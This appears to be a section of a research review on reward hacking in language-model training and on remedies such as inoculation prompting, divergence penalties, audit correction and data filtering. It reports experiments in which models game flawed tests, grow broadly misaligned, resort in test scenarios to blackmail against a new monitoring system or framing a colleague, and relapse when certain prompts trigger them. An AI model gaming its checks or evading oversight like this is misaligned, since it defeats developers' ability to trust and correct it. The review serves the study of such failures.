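In these simulators, then, hacking depended on reaching unusual situations, but a language model's shortcut may not be unusual. The lookup table in the leap-year example started at 1% of responses, and adopting it fully gave a $\chi^2$ divergence of 99. For a shortcut that starts at 30%, the divergence would be only 2.3. If an earlier training stage has made a shortcut common, both penalties will be small even if the model adopts it fully.

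### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to change what the model learns from hacking, whereas the remedies above are meant to prevent the hacking. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that permits or even requests the shortcut, then remove the instruction after training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in supervised fine-tuning. To prevent a model from learning to cheat on tests, for example, the researchers changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the tests provided. In four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the skill the training was meant to teach. Prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training worked better.

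A softmax policy would behave this way. When it imitates a response, the push on that response's logit is proportional to one minus the response's probability. That factor is 0.99 for a response that starts at 1%, but only 0.1 if the prompt has already raised the probability to 90%, so training changes the model less. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the prompts that a model normally receives.

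In reinforcement learning, a permissive prompt can affect how often the model hacks and whether hacking leads to other misconduct. Most of the evidence for a benefit is about preventing that other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained with a permissive prompt still hacked but did not become misaligned more broadly.

*Shallow Beliefs* reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on programming problems with incorrect tests. The permissive prompt told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The researchers measured misalignment with an automated audit and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to hack without the permissive prompt became more misaligned, while those trained with it scored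 about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

Both groups could earn reward from the same exploits, so rewarding hacks isn't enough to explain the spread. The model's associations with hacking seem to matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents that linked hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views after it learned to hack. But an existing association was harder to override. Models trained on the earlier documents, which presented hacking as acceptable, ended up more misaligned than ordinary hackers, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 per run compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

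Golechha and colleagues, however, found no measurable benefit from the permissive prompt in the open models they tested. *Shallow Beliefs* offers no explanation for the difference, and the two studies used different models and environments.

The effect on the hacking rate depends on when one measures it. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that permission can speed up hacking during training, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that prohibitions slowed it down. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models hacked in nearly 100% of attempts with the inoculation prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it. The models may not have become good at the task, though, because training had few honest solutions to reinforce if nearly every rewarded rollout was a hack.

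### When the behaviour comes back

Other experiments suggest that an inoculated model still learns the unwanted behaviour but ties it to a context. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Tan and colleagues with the same short title, fine-tuned models on insecure code with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The models behaved well by default, but telling them they were evil easily brought the misconduct back. Mentioning code in the system prompt also brought some of it back, even when the prompt said the model writes secure code.

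*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem in GPT-4.1, including under harmless prompts. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), misconduct returned when the prompt described the model as *not* a malicious, evil assistant. An alternative method using adapters (small sets of extra weights) substantially reduced these unintended triggers.

Moving the inoculation to an earlier training stage didn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes teaching a model an invented word for a quarantined context, then using that word in prompts during later fine-tuning on risky advice. Every test prompt that resembled the training prompts increased misalignment. These prompts had no effect before fine-tuning, so the model learned to associate them with misalignment during fine-tuning.

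Most of these tests used supervised fine-tuning, and some used prompts that asked for outright malice, so the leakage after reinforcement learning with a milder prompt could be smaller. Repeated training adds another risk because an inoculated policy may hack in almost every rollout. If developers remove the permissive prompt and fine-tune the next model on those rollouts, they would teach it to hack under ordinary prompts. Keeping the prompt in the data or filtering out the hacks might prevent this, but none of these experiments tested either option across several rounds.

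### Which claim each remedy addresses

The remedies act at different points in training, so we can't infer from one remedy's success whether another is needed. The table includes several from earlier sections.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main target | Tested over several rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit correction | Direction of each update | Selection | No |
| Advantage Modification | Reward for suspected hacks | Selection | No |
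| Stricter verifier | Which responses earn reward | Selection | No |
| KL and χ² penalties | Distance from a reference policy | Amplification | No |
| Choice of curriculum | Order of the problems | Amplification | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Context in which the model learns the hack | Spread to other misconduct | No |
| Restarting the policy and pooling preference data | What the next round inherits | Accumulation | Yes, over four rounds, but only for average reward |
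| Filtering creature words | Fine-tuning data for the next model | Accumulation | Used by OpenAI, without a controlled comparison |

Each of the 20 "rounds" of training that Moya and colleagues describe is a single update, so the remedies with the clearest effect on a known shortcut have been tested only within one run.

A remedy that works within one run may still leave enough hacks to cause problems in the next. With projected audit correction and every accepted response audited, hacks still made up about 1.7% of the responses that passed the verifier. In *Countdown-Code*, a similar share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to make two of the models cheat almost every time after reinforcement learning. The tasks and models differ, but a developer who reused the audited policy's accepted responses as training data would have reason to filter them again.
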